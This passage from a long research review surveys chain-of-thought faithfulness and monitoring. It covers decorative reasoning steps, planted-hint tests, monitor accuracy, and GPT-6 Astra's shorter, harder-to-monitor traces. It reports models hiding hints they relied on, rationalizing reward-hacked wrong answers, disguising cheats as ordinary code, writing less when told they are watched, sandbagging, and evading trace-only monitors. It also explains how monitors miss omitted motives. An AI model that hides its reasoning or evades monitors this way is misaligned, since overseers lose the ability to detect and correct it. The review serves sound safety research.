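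Some of this reasoning may have been visible in the text. In one example, Qwen2.5-14B used the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that an expression was at least 16, and at that step the logit lens gave the answer a probability of 0.00. The probability reached 1.00 only at the next step, where the model wrote "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The important reasoning was therefore already in the text before the logit lens detected the answer.

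The researchers write that they "do not conclude that long CoT is generally empty or useless", and note that on some harder tasks the model's answer really does change midway through the trace.

### Steps that decorate the answer

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, scored individual steps instead of looking for one turning point. They changed the numbers in a step by up to 3, forced an answer immediately afterwards, and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. (If a step had no numbers, they deleted it.) They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. The True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two changes:

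$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{altered}}|\big)$$

The team takes the second measurement because a useful step can look unnecessary when the steps before it are intact. For example, changing a step might lower confidence from 0.90 to 0.88 with those earlier steps intact, but from 0.60 to 0.20 with them altered. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.02 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.21. The team treats steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative.

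By this measure, nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B's traces on MATH problems were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. High- and low-scoring steps were mixed together, and later steps scored higher on average.

Higher scores for later steps seem to conflict with the idea that text stops mattering once the answer has settled. The scoring method probably explains some of this conflict. An early step may set up a solution that the model hasn't finished, so if the model is forced to answer right after that step, its answer will be poor with or without it. In the planet example, deleting step 2 might leave the probability of B near 0.25, giving step 2 a score near zero even if step 3 built on it. Some steps that look decorative may therefore be ones that later steps depend on.

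Still, a lot of the low-scoring text was dispensable. Nemotron3-Super kept most of its accuracy on MATH when the team removed the lowest-scoring half of its steps, but lost accuracy quickly when they removed high-scoring ones. They also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened traces. Its reasoning on MATH fell from 732 tokens to 488, and its accuracy stayed at 88%. (The paper calls this a 66% reduction, but it is a reduction of a third.)

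Zhao and colleagues, Boppana and colleagues, and *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* all found that some reasoning text affects the answer and some barely does, and that ordinary-looking reasoning can be either kind. The evidence on model size is less consistent. Boppana and colleagues found that larger models commit to an answer earlier, while Zhao and colleagues found that they generally write fewer decorative steps. The first comparison used knowledge questions, which a larger model is more likely to answer from memory, and the second used competition mathematics.

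### Could the extra text be checking?

The extra text may be a check that happened to find nothing wrong. Many of these measurements, like the redundancy scores for R1, rely on hindsight, so they can't rule this out.

Suppose a model reaches a confident answer at step 3 in each of 100 traces, and 95 of the answers are right. It then spends seven more steps checking each answer and corrects three of the five wrong ones. A researcher looking back would find 97 traces in which the answer settled at step 3 and the later steps changed nothing. In the other three, the answer settled later, so the researcher would count the successful checks as part of the useful reasoning. Yet stopping every trace at step 3 would lower accuracy from 98% to 95%.

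*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* tries to answer this objection with 314 traces containing 1,704 confabulated steps. The model's internal answer did not change during any of these steps, and the team argues that real checking would have caused at least a few revisions. But they counted a step as confabulated only if the probability changed by less than 0.02. A check that overturned the answer would have changed the probability much more, so they would have put that step in another class.

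Stopping a trace without knowing what comes next is a fairer test. Boppana and colleagues simulated stopping R1 once the probe's confidence reached a threshold. This kept 97% of R1's accuracy on both benchmarks, while saving 68% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux with a 95% threshold and 50% on GPQA-Diamond with an 80% threshold. So the skipped text added little accuracy for its length, though some of it did help. In one trace, the probe's confidence was 90% for an answer that followed the rules of Python 2. At step 38, R1 brought up how Python 3 differs and corrected its answer.

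The same study offers some evidence that words of doubt reflect real uncertainty. Backtracking, reconsideration and sudden realizations appeared 0.020 times per step in the R1 traces where the probe was at least 90% confident throughout, and 0.045 times per step in R1's other traces. But these moments didn't reliably occur near shifts in the probe's confidence.

*First Try Matters* (2025) reports that more than 90% of reflections in eight models confirmed the existing answer, and that usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. A low correction rate doesn't show that checking is only for display, since checking a right answer should confirm it. The models' tendency to reflect more on easier problems, where they presumably had less to correct, is more suspicious.

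Planted errors provide the clearest evidence of ineffective checking. Zhao and colleagues altered numbers in a model's earlier steps but left its later check correct. In some cases, the model still gave a wrong answer. The team then changed the model's activations during the check to make them more like those for high-scoring steps. At best, this corrected about 51% of the wrong answers, so the checks often contained enough information to fix the error, but the model wasn't using it.

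A better test would plant an error before the model writes its check, then let it continue freely. If the model corrects more errors this way than when it has to answer at once, its checking is useful. The errors should resemble ones the model makes itself, and researchers should also count the right answers that checking spoils. In a small experiment in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, the team asked models to verify their finished reasoning on 40 questions per benchmark. Qwen 3.5 9B's accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 10% to 62.5%, but Llama's on PrOntoQA fell from 87.5% to 65%. (Guessing would score about 25% on GPQA-Diamond, so some of Qwen's gain may have come from giving a usable answer at all.)

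Testing steps one at a time can also make a useful step look unnecessary. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied addition in Olmo-3 7B, an open model with published copies from several stages of training. In the final copy, blocking attention to a sentence that used a carried digit did little more damage than blocking a random sentence. Blocking both that sentence and the one before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair. The model could probably recover the carry from either sentence, so blocking only one had little extra effect.

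### Whether outcome-based training is the cause

Boppana and colleagues suggest that outcome-based rewards could produce this pattern because staying relevant and avoiding falsehoods usually helps a model reach the right answer, while being brief or stating a conclusion early does not. This is consistent with the redundancy expected when a reward ignores length, but they didn't compare models trained with and without outcome-based rewards.

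The comparison of Qwen2.5 models with their R1-distilled counterparts comes closer. At 7 billion parameters, confabulated steps made up 53.0% of mismatches in the chat model and 57.9% in the distilled one. At 32 billion, their share was lower in the distilled model (37.4%, against 57.6% in the chat model), while the share of contradictory states was higher (28.9% against 7.1%). The effect therefore isn't consistent across sizes. The distilled models also learned by imitating R1's outputs, and the team acknowledges that the whole process mixes reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning and distillation. Since the pattern was already common in the chat models, a model can probably acquire it without reasoning training. One possible source is worked solutions in the training text, whose writers often knew the answer before they began.

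Dalton followed one model through supervised fine-tuning, training on preferred responses, and then RLVR. Traces written after RLVR led all three versions of the model to the right sum more often than traces from the earlier stages. This counts against the idea that outcome-based training simply fills traces with text that doesn't help the model reach the answer. But the data also changed between stages, so the reward may not have caused the improvement. Dalton also left out unfinished traces, which were a particular problem after RLVR.

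Yu and colleagues compared models before and after outcome-based training on their 40 puzzle tasks, but their causal-importance score doesn't locate the point in the reasoning where an answer settles. To test directly whether outcome-based training makes answers settle earlier, researchers could train two copies of the same model on the same problems, one with outcome-based rewards and the other to imitate correct traces. They would save versions of both throughout training and measure where in the reasoning each version's answers settle. Both copies might settle earlier simply because they improve at the task, so a fair comparison would use versions with the same accuracy.

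## Planted hints: what a reader of the reasoning can catch

A monitor can catch misbehaviour even if much of the trace played no part in producing the answer, as long as some sentence in it reveals the misbehaviour. Researchers test whether traces are this revealing by planting a hint in a question and checking whether a reader can tell from the trace that the model used it. Models usually don't mention hints they can use without written reasoning, but when they have to work a hint out in writing, readers nearly always catch it. The hardest cases are those where a model needs its trace to reach the answer but doesn't need to write down what influenced it.

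### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect monitoring to work. The first, necessity, is that a model uses its trace as working memory, so if a misdeed takes enough reasoning, some of that reasoning should appear there. The second, propensity, is that models often write down their intentions even when they don't need to. Traces have included "Let's hack" and "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". Developers train a chat assistant's replies to look helpful and harmless, but an outcome-based reward doesn't directly penalize such lines in the trace.

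Both reasons have limits. Even on a hard task, the part of the reasoning that would reveal misbehaviour could be missing or unreadable, and some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning. Tendency can expose misbehaviour, but a trace that shows none is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

The uninformative traces in earlier experiments weaken these reasons in different ways.

| Kind of trace | Necessity | Tendency |
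|---|---|---|
| Shrinking traces in image classification | Never applied, since the models did as well or better without writing | Weaker, since a model that writes little reveals little |
| Traces under a length penalty | Still covers steps the model can't do without writing | Weaker, since optional sentences cost reward |
| Loan approvals | Covered only some of the decisions | Failed, since the model never gave nationality as a reason |
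| Ritualistic puzzle traces | Didn't apply, since models did no worse when they answered directly | Weaker, since stock phrases took the place of reasoning |
| o3's odd vocabulary | May apply, but a reader may not understand the words | Weaker for the same reason |
| Text written after the answer has settled | Doesn't cover that text | Partly intact, since the text may still mention what the model relied on |

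In most of these cases a monitor has to rely on tendency, so it matters how strong that tendency is.

### Hints the model can use at a glance

Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning trace mentions a hint that the model used. The team asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were neutral, such as invented metadata that included the answer, or a remark that a Stanford professor had chosen A. Others were more troubling, such as a message telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to the system and that the correct answer was A.

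Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1 39%. For the group of hints that included the unauthorized access message, Claude's rate was 41% and R1's was 19%. Traces that left out the hint were substantially longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

Models also tended to mention the hint less often on harder questions. This doesn't necessarily count against the argument from necessity, because a harder question doesn't make the hint harder to use, and a model that can't solve a physics problem can still copy the letter A from the hint.

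Some of the answers that didn't mention the hint may not have relied on it. METR twice gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the same 198 graduate-level science questions, with no hints. The model got 52 wrong the first time, then got 16 of those right the second time. If a hint had pointed to the correct answer, those 16 changes would have looked like unacknowledged uses of it. Anthropic corrected for guessing, but assumed that a guess was equally likely to land on any option. A model that has ruled out two options will guess right more often than that, so the 25% and 39% figures are probably somewhat too low.

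Anthropic then tested whether outcome-based training would help. The team expected that a model trained to rely on its trace for hard mathematics and coding problems would also mention hints more often. Mentions initially rose by 63% of their starting rate on one set of questions and by 41% on another. But even with much more training, the rate never passed 28% on MMLU's general-knowledge questions or 20% on GPQA's science questions. The reward favoured traces that helped solve problems, and mentioning a hint doesn't do that.

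Another experiment rewarded the model for following hints to wrong answers. This is a simple form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task as intended. The model learned to follow the hints on more than 99% of prompts, but in most test scenarios it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. When one question asked which of four things increases cancer risk, with a hint pointing to fish, the model wrote a long case for fish and never mentioned the hint. Lucky guesses can't explain this result, because the hinted answers were wrong and the model chose them almost every time.

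As in the loan experiment, the reward favoured a rule simple enough to apply without written reasoning, and the model justified its answers on other grounds. Anthropic acknowledged that its questions weren't hard enough to require a trace, so we can learn little from the results about tasks that do require one.

### Hints the model has to work out

METR's reply, published that August, made the hints harder to use. One was a fake software update that gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. To use it, a model has to count the phrase's 54 characters and add the two numbers to get 4,056.

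The team wrote 131 clues, some simple and some complex, and tested them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B. For each clue, they estimated how likely the model was to get the answer without writing anything. They classified the clue as requiring a trace if the probability was 1% or less, and as trivial if it was 99% or more. The three Anthropic clues that METR copied were trivial for every model.

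METR also replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers. It kept only problems that the model had failed in all ten attempts, so a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue.

In 21,272 traces where the model had to write out its reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed the steps for working it out. Those three may have been labelling errors.

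This standard is looser than Anthropic's, which required the model to acknowledge the hint. By Anthropic's standard, the models were unreliable even on complex clues. METR illustrates the difference with an invented trace for the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". In the trace, the model writes that it was told in a dream to multiply 8 and 2, later adds 7, and answers 23. The dream is made up, but a reader can still see how the model got 23.

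An unfaithful trace can also be useful because a monitor can notice that the reasoning doesn't support the answer. METR had o3 judge whether a model had used a clue, showing it the problem, the trace and the answer, but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the cases where the model had used the clue, and correctly cleared 96.2% of the cases where it hadn't. Even for trivial clues, it caught about 99%. Inventing a convincing derivation of 4,056 for a problem the model can't solve is much harder than writing a plausible case for fish.

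The detector's task was easier than a real monitor's would be. The traces with clues came from problems the model couldn't solve and those without clues from problems it could, so some of the detector's success may have come from recognizing failed attempts at the mathematics. METR also used a prompt that pushed the models to use the clues, because they had ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. This prompt may have led the models to mention the clues more often.

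If one trace in 1,000 involved misbehaviour, this detector would flag about 38 traces without misbehaviour for each one with it. Korbak and colleagues point out that this many false alarms can be acceptable when each one does little harm, for example if the system can have the model try again.

### Casual remarks and direct instructions

In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested how much it matters how the prompt presents a hint. In one of their tests, seven reasoning models made everyday choices, such as which flight to book. The prompt included a detail meant to push the model away from its usual choice, such as criticism of an airline's labour practices. The user either mentioned the detail in passing or told the model to act on it and hide having done so.

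When the detail changed a model's choice, a monitor based on GPT-5 caught its influence 62% of the time if the user had asked for concealment, but only 16% of the time if the user had mentioned the detail in passing. This difference makes sense because the models often revealed the instruction to conceal in what they wrote, and a passing mention came with no such instruction. The monitor missed these cases even though the researchers had told it exactly which detail to look for.

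An ordinary system prompt meant to reduce bias, with instructions to focus on practical matters such as price and timing, made detection even harder. The remark still changed the models' choices almost as often as before, but the monitor caught only 5% of the changed choices.

The researchers then made the remark harder to use. The model had to work out that an airline's parent company had mistreated workers, by connecting facts about licences, contractors and a fine for withholding overtime pay, instead of being told so directly. Among the remarks that could be rewritten this way, detection rose from 12% to 51%. That supports the argument from necessity, but the monitor still missed about half of the cases, far more than METR's detector did. One likely reason is that METR's clues supplied the whole answer, while a remark about an airline only influences a choice that the model can still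 justify by price.

The stronger models also needed longer chains before they had to write anything down. Six links were enough for most models, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 needed 15. If this continues, fewer influences will require writing as models improve. (For the Claude models, the monitor saw only a summary of the trace, so some of their low scores may reflect what the summary left out.)

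The tendency also varies a lot by task. When models chose a software library for a coding job, the monitor caught 93% of the choices that a casual remark had changed.

### Computing and rationalizing

*When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes traces that compute an answer from traces that rationalize one the model has already reached. This distinction explains much of the difference between Anthropic's results and METR's. A model can copy the letter A from a hint and write any justification for it, but to count 54 characters it has to write out at least some of the real work.

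But a model can compute its answer in the trace without mentioning an important influence on it. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical records. Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions using 22 facts about a patient. The team looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a trace. Then they removed one fact at a time and measured how often the model still got the diagnosis right.

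The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. Yet the traces almost never gave either fact as a reason. The team didn't count a mention as a reason if the trace only repeated the fact while listing the patient's details.

The team tested whether the model worked out most of the diagnosis in its trace and took the patient's sex into account only at the end, without writing anything more. They took traces that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and found the point in each where the answer settled. They then added the patient's sex to the prompt and made the model answer immediately. This produced only about 7% of the full effect, and about 14% for the thyroxine field, so most of the influence must have worked by changing what the model wrote.

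A trace can mislead a monitor even when it is causally important. Suppose a patient's sex leads a model to discuss one blood test at length and another only briefly. Every sentence in the trace could be true, and the diagnosis could depend on all of them, but a reader would still think the blood tests alone had decided it. Nationality affected the reasoning in much the same way in the loan experiment, but in the thyroid cases the model could almost never have reached the diagnosis without the trace.

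That last point is somewhat uncertain, because the team measured what the model could do without a trace by making it complete the words "The final answer is:", and a reasoning model may do badly in that format for other reasons. But the change of format wouldn't explain why adding the patient's sex at the end had so little effect.

Anwar and colleagues offer a general explanation for such gaps. Training shapes a trace to help the model produce a high-scoring answer, while a monitor uses the same text for a different purpose. Producing the answer requires intermediate results, but the trace doesn't have to explain why the model favored one line of reasoning over another.

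*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes the same problem and argues that it matters less than it might seem. A hidden influence can tip a model toward one plausible step over another, and a reader looking for gaps in the logic won't find any. This could lead to some harmful decisions, but the post argues that it couldn't support complex scheming, which requires the model to work out a plan. Bürger and colleagues similarly expect monitoring to become reliable when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on what the monitor is looking for. METR's results with complex clues fit that prediction. A biased hiring decision probably doesn't take many steps, so a monitor that would catch a plan to sabotage a computer system could miss it.

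*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) found that a hint can change the answer by changing the trace, even when the trace never mentions it, and argues that omitting the hint doesn't prove that a trace is unfaithful. That's a fair point about what the model computed, but it doesn't help a monitor that needs to find out whether there was a hint.

### Three kinds of monitoring test

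Hints test only one thing a monitor might want to know. OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, from December 2025, used 13 evaluations of three kinds.

| Kind of evaluation | What the monitor has to work out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the prompt influenced the model's behaviour | Did a hint change the answer? |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Which theorem did it use to solve the problem? |
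| Outcome-property | Whether the result has some measurable property | Did the model cheat on a coding task? |

Process evaluations use tasks with only a few possible solutions, which human experts list in advance. For outcome-property evaluations, researchers need a reliable way to check the result so they know whether the monitor was right.

OpenAI scores all three kinds with a measure called g-mean², which rewards a monitor both for catching what it should and for avoiding false alarms. It is the product of the monitor's true positive and true negative rates (the square of their geometric mean), so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

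Experiments with planted hints need an adjustment because some models would have given the hinted answer without the hint. Suppose researchers ask a model the same question 100 times with a hint and 100 times without it, and get these hypothetical results.

| | With the hint | Without the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the hinted answer | 60 | 30 |
| Monitor's flags | 24 of those 60, and 4 of the other 40 | 10 of all 100 |

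The hint raised the number of hinted answers from 30 to 60, so it caused at least 30 of the 60, or half. The monitor flagged 24 of the 60, which is 40%. Dividing 40% by one half gives an adjusted detection rate of 80%. In symbols, if *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>0</sub> are the shares of hinted answers with and without the hint, and *f* is the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags when the hint is present, then

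$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1}\right)\times\sqrt{s_0\,s_1}$$

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* gives this form. Here *s*<sub>0</sub> is the share of hint-free runs that the monitor does not flag, and *s*<sub>1</sub> is the same share for runs where the hint was present but the model gave another answer. Both are 0.9 in the example, so the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

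The adjusted detection rate may be too high, because nobody knows which 30 of the 60 answers the hint caused. If all 24 flags fell on those answers, the monitor caught 80% of them, but if they all fell on the other 30, it caught none. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) shows that the adjusted rate is an upper limit on the true rate, and that the uncertainty disappears when the model never gives the hinted answer without the hint. METR came close to this condition by using problems that the model couldn't solve.

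The adjustment also means these scores aren't comparable with Anthropic's percentages. In the invented example, the monitor flagged only 40% of the model's hinted answers, but the model still scored 0.72.

### Traces, actions and longer reasoning

In almost every setting that OpenAI tested, a monitor did much better with the trace than with only the model's actions and final output. Letting the monitor think for longer also helped more when it could read the trace. So although traces leave things out, they contain information that a monitor can't get from behaviour alone.

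OpenAI describes most leading models as fairly monitorable, with one clear weakness on Scruples, a test of whether a monitor can recognize reasoning about pleasing the user. Duzan and Cooper Stickland put the overall score at roughly 0.7 to 0.8. On their own four tests with casual remarks and other unflagged hints, the scores were 0.16, 0.49, 0.18 and 0.81. A good average is therefore a poor guide to how well a monitor will catch a particular kind of influence.

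Models were generally easier to monitor when they reasoned for longer, but a model needs only one sentence to acknowledge that a user's opinion swayed its answer. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* trained three small models with different kinds of length pressure, including the Kimi reward. The models mostly continued to acknowledge such influences at about the same rate, even with much shorter traces. Monitorability suffered mainly under very heavy compression. The loss depended on how far the trace had shrunk from its original length, so a model with longer traces could be harder to monitor than one with shorter traces.

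The same study found that in 11 of 15 cases, the shorter traces were less useful for predicting how the model would answer similar questions, mostly because the models had become less consistent. One model originally based its diabetes predictions mainly on a patient's glucose level. After training, it still presented raised glucose as the main risk factor in its traces, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. A better-written trace couldn't fix that, because the model might answer the same question differently next time.

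### What reinforcement learning did to the scores

OpenAI also measured monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early on and then changed little. Anthropic saw a similar early rise and plateau in how often Claude mentioned hints. Neither result suggests that outcome-based training steadily destroys the evidence a monitor needs, or that more of the same training will supply the evidence that is still missing.

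One of OpenAI's tests did seem to show a decline. It measured whether a monitor could catch a model sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, and the score fell late in training. Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. They had kept every problem on which the intervention appeared to increase sandbagging, but with only 30 samples per condition, chance alone makes the effect look positive on about half of the problems where there is no effect. Because the model hardly sandbagged late in training, many of the remaining wrong answers were ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging for the monitor to catch.

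The team now uses 60% of the samples to choose which problems to include and the rest to calculate the score. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of the problems qualify, so the team no longer reports a score for those steps. This removes the evidence of a decline, but it doesn't show that sandbagging would still have been easy to catch, because too little sandbagging remained to test.

Training directly against a monitor can teach a model to conceal its reasoning, and OpenAI tries to avoid putting strong pressure of this kind on reasoning traces. Two runs are a small sample, and OpenAI warned that much larger runs could make models harder to monitor even without that pressure. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

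## GPT-6 Astra: shorter reasoning and harder monitoring

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, on September 3, 2026. Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, mainly because it wrote less. Its reasoning traces were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often lacked the evidence a monitor needed. Astra could also solve harder problems without a trace and was much better at following instructions about what to write in one. OpenAI's policy was to reward outcomes and leave the reasoning unsupervised, so Astra is a large-scale test of whether that policy keeps traces useful.

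### Traces, actions or both

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, compares monitors with access to different evidence. Each monitor was GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI used its earlier evaluation suite with some additions.

| What the monitor saw besides the prompt | Astra's monitorability compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Trace only | Lower at most trace lengths, though the gap narrowed for long traces |
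| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most output lengths |

The monitor with access to everything did worse on Astra than on Sol, even though Astra's actions were more revealing. Sol's traces had given that monitor a lot of evidence, and the extra evidence in Astra's actions didn't make up for the loss. Monitors that could read traces still did substantially better than those that saw only actions.

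Comparing traces of similar length helps to distinguish missing text from misleading text. On three tests, including one of covert side tasks and one of impossible coding problems, the gap largely closed once Astra's traces were long enough, but it remained on two others. In one of those, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions, but the trace gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the opinion, much as the loan model had left out nationality.

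On the impossible coding problems, Astra often described a cheat as ordinary code organization, while Sol wrote more openly about bypassing a constraint. OpenAI considers this consistent with more motivated reasoning, but not necessarily with deliberate concealment.

The decline is steeper if we compare the models at the same effort setting, because Astra writes much less than Sol at medium effort. Matching traces by length better shows what changed in the text, but matching by effort setting is closer to how monitoring will work in practice.

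The improvement in action monitoring was partly real. On the patient-opinion questions and a set of encoded science questions, Astra's final answers more often mentioned what had influenced them. In other tests, the higher score was weaker evidence of improvement. In one, both models hid confidential figures in their work, and Astra hid them less skilfully. In another, most of the difference came from two cases in which Sol's long traces had confused the monitor. OpenAI also acknowledges that it is often impossible to tell an honest mistake from deliberate underperformance by looking at actions alone.

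OpenAI released Astra anyway because its tests suggested that the model was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This is encouraging, but flags could fall partly because a model has become harder to monitor. OpenAI also had behavioural tests that didn't depend on reading traces.

Apollo, an outside evaluator, found that Astra's reasoning traces mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" effort setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Given this awareness and the short time for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

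### Half an hour of work without a trace

A no-CoT time horizon measures how hard a problem a model can solve when it has to answer immediately. Researchers collect problems, estimate how long each would take a skilled person, and find the length at which the model succeeds half the time. A simple curve for this is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the time a person would need, *h* is the model's horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as problems get longer. With a horizon of 30 minutes and β = 1, the model would solve 75% of 10-minute problems and 25% of 90-minute ones. The minutes measure difficulty for people. The model itself may answer in a second.

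Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on competition mathematics and estimated a horizon of 30.9 minutes, almost nine times Sol's 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that contamination might have inflated the estimate, since Astra could have remembered answers if the problems or close variants of them were in its training data. AISI also had little time for testing, and it didn't test whether Astra could evade monitors in practice.

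A second estimate makes it less likely that contamination of one set of problems explains the whole jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider collection of tasks from an earlier study, *Think Fast*, and put the horizon at probably 15–40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra solved nearly every task, so researchers had to guess the task length at which its success rate would drop to half.

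Astra improved most clearly on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as following a chain of lookups. That weakens the argument from necessity, because Astra can do more reasoning before it has to write any of it down. *Think Fast*, using data up to April 2026, forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. Even the low end of the range for Astra passed 7 minutes more than a year early.

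A half-hour horizon on competition problems doesn't mean that an AI agent can work unobserved for half an hour. Those problems fit in one prompt and have short answers, whereas an agent working on a computer has to open files, run commands and respond to the results, and each action leaves a record. Shorter reasoning hinders monitoring most when a decision needs thought but little action, such as whether to do badly on a test.

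### Control over the trace

A model that can do more reasoning without writing it down can leave more out of its trace. To leave out something specific, it must also be able to control what it writes. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, a March 2026 paper written in collaboration with OpenAI, introduced a test of this ability called CoT-Control. The test gives a model a problem and an instruction about its trace, such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such instructions 2.7% of the time in its traces and 61.9% of the time in its final outputs. OpenAI's announcement added "and that's good" to the paper's title, because a model that can't control its trace will struggle to keep evidence out of it.

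Six months later, that reassurance had weakened. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. In one example, which required the models to answer a trivia question without reasoning about it, the two older models discussed the instruction and then the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then gave the right answer. AISI's own test also found an increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra, although control still fell sharply over longer stretches of reasoning.

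The March paper found that control increases with model size but decreases with more reinforcement learning. OpenAI found that Astra's control rose during reinforcement learning. Trace length may explain part of the earlier pattern, because reinforcement learning often lengthens traces and instructions are harder to obey over a longer text. Length can't explain all of the difference between Astra and Sol, which remains large in traces of similar length. The effect of reinforcement learning on control may depend on what the training tasks reward. For example, practice at following detailed instructions in outputs could carry over to traces. OpenAI was still investigating the cause when it released Astra.

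OpenAI also tested whether Astra could use these abilities to avoid detection, mostly by instructing it to misbehave in secret. Astra evaded monitors that read only its traces more often than Sol did, especially when it used little reasoning. In one test, telling Astra that a monitor was reading its trace made it write much less. Monitors that saw both its traces and its actions caught nearly all of its sabotage, though OpenAI's production system sometimes failed to treat it as urgent. Deliberate underperformance was harder to detect, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch this reliably if Astra tried to hide it.

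Astra did much worse at hiding work that it needed to write down. OpenAI gave it secret mathematics problems to solve alongside a programming task, each requiring at least 1,000 tokens. A monitor with access to everything always detected the secret work. OpenAI infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that doesn't require written reasoning.

That inference is reasonable if the required reasoning would reveal the misbehaviour. But a model could write out the innocent parts of a task and omit its motive, as the model in the thyroid study left out the influence of the patient's sex. The mathematics test also made the monitor's task easier, because its instructions were to look for irrelevant mathematics.

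### Better prediction

OpenAI's explanation changed somewhat between September and November. In the system card, OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the traces, and noted that control had risen along with no-CoT capability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 10, 2026) examined how several possible causes affected those two abilities.

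| Possible cause | Effect that OpenAI reports |
|---|---|
| Better pretraining, measured by lower perplexity | Increases no-CoT capability |
| Changes to the network's architecture | Some increase no-CoT capability |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over traces |
| Training data written by models | Can increase control over traces |

OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that together they indicate that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning traces.

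Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* tokens, it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model gives every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing at random among four equally likely tokens each time. A perfect predictor would score 1. Scores are comparable only when the models predict the same text, divided into tokens in the same way.

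Pretraining encourages some unwritten reasoning before a model receives any reward for its answers, because much of the text that models learn from gives results without the working. A page might contain "17 × 24 = 408" without the intermediate products, 340 and 68. A model that can do the multiplication within its layers will give "408" a higher probability, so its perplexity on that page will be lower. If this is a large part of the explanation for Astra, changing the reinforcement learning alone won't solve the problem.

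The LessWrong post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, December 5, 2026) argues that lowering perplexity reliably increases what models can do without a chain of thought. It calls on all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models, as OpenAI has done.

The post also questions whether perplexity explains Astra. Astra appeared to fit OpenAI's trend line, but OpenAI had included it when fitting that line. A fitted line moves toward every point used to fit it, and a point at the far end can move it a lot. The post refits the line using only earlier models. According to Barlark's *Perplexity Goes Down, Model Goes Quiet* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Astra then lies about 6.6 standard deviations above the line on one benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, lies about 8 above it on another.

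Such large departures suggest that something besides better prediction gave Astra its no-CoT capability, but they don't show what it was. The true relationship might curve upward beyond the range of the earlier models, in which case a straight line would underestimate any much better model. Contamination could also put a model above the line. But draganover's preferred explanation is plausible, because OpenAI had reportedly changed how much computation Astra could do before writing each token.

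### Running the layers again

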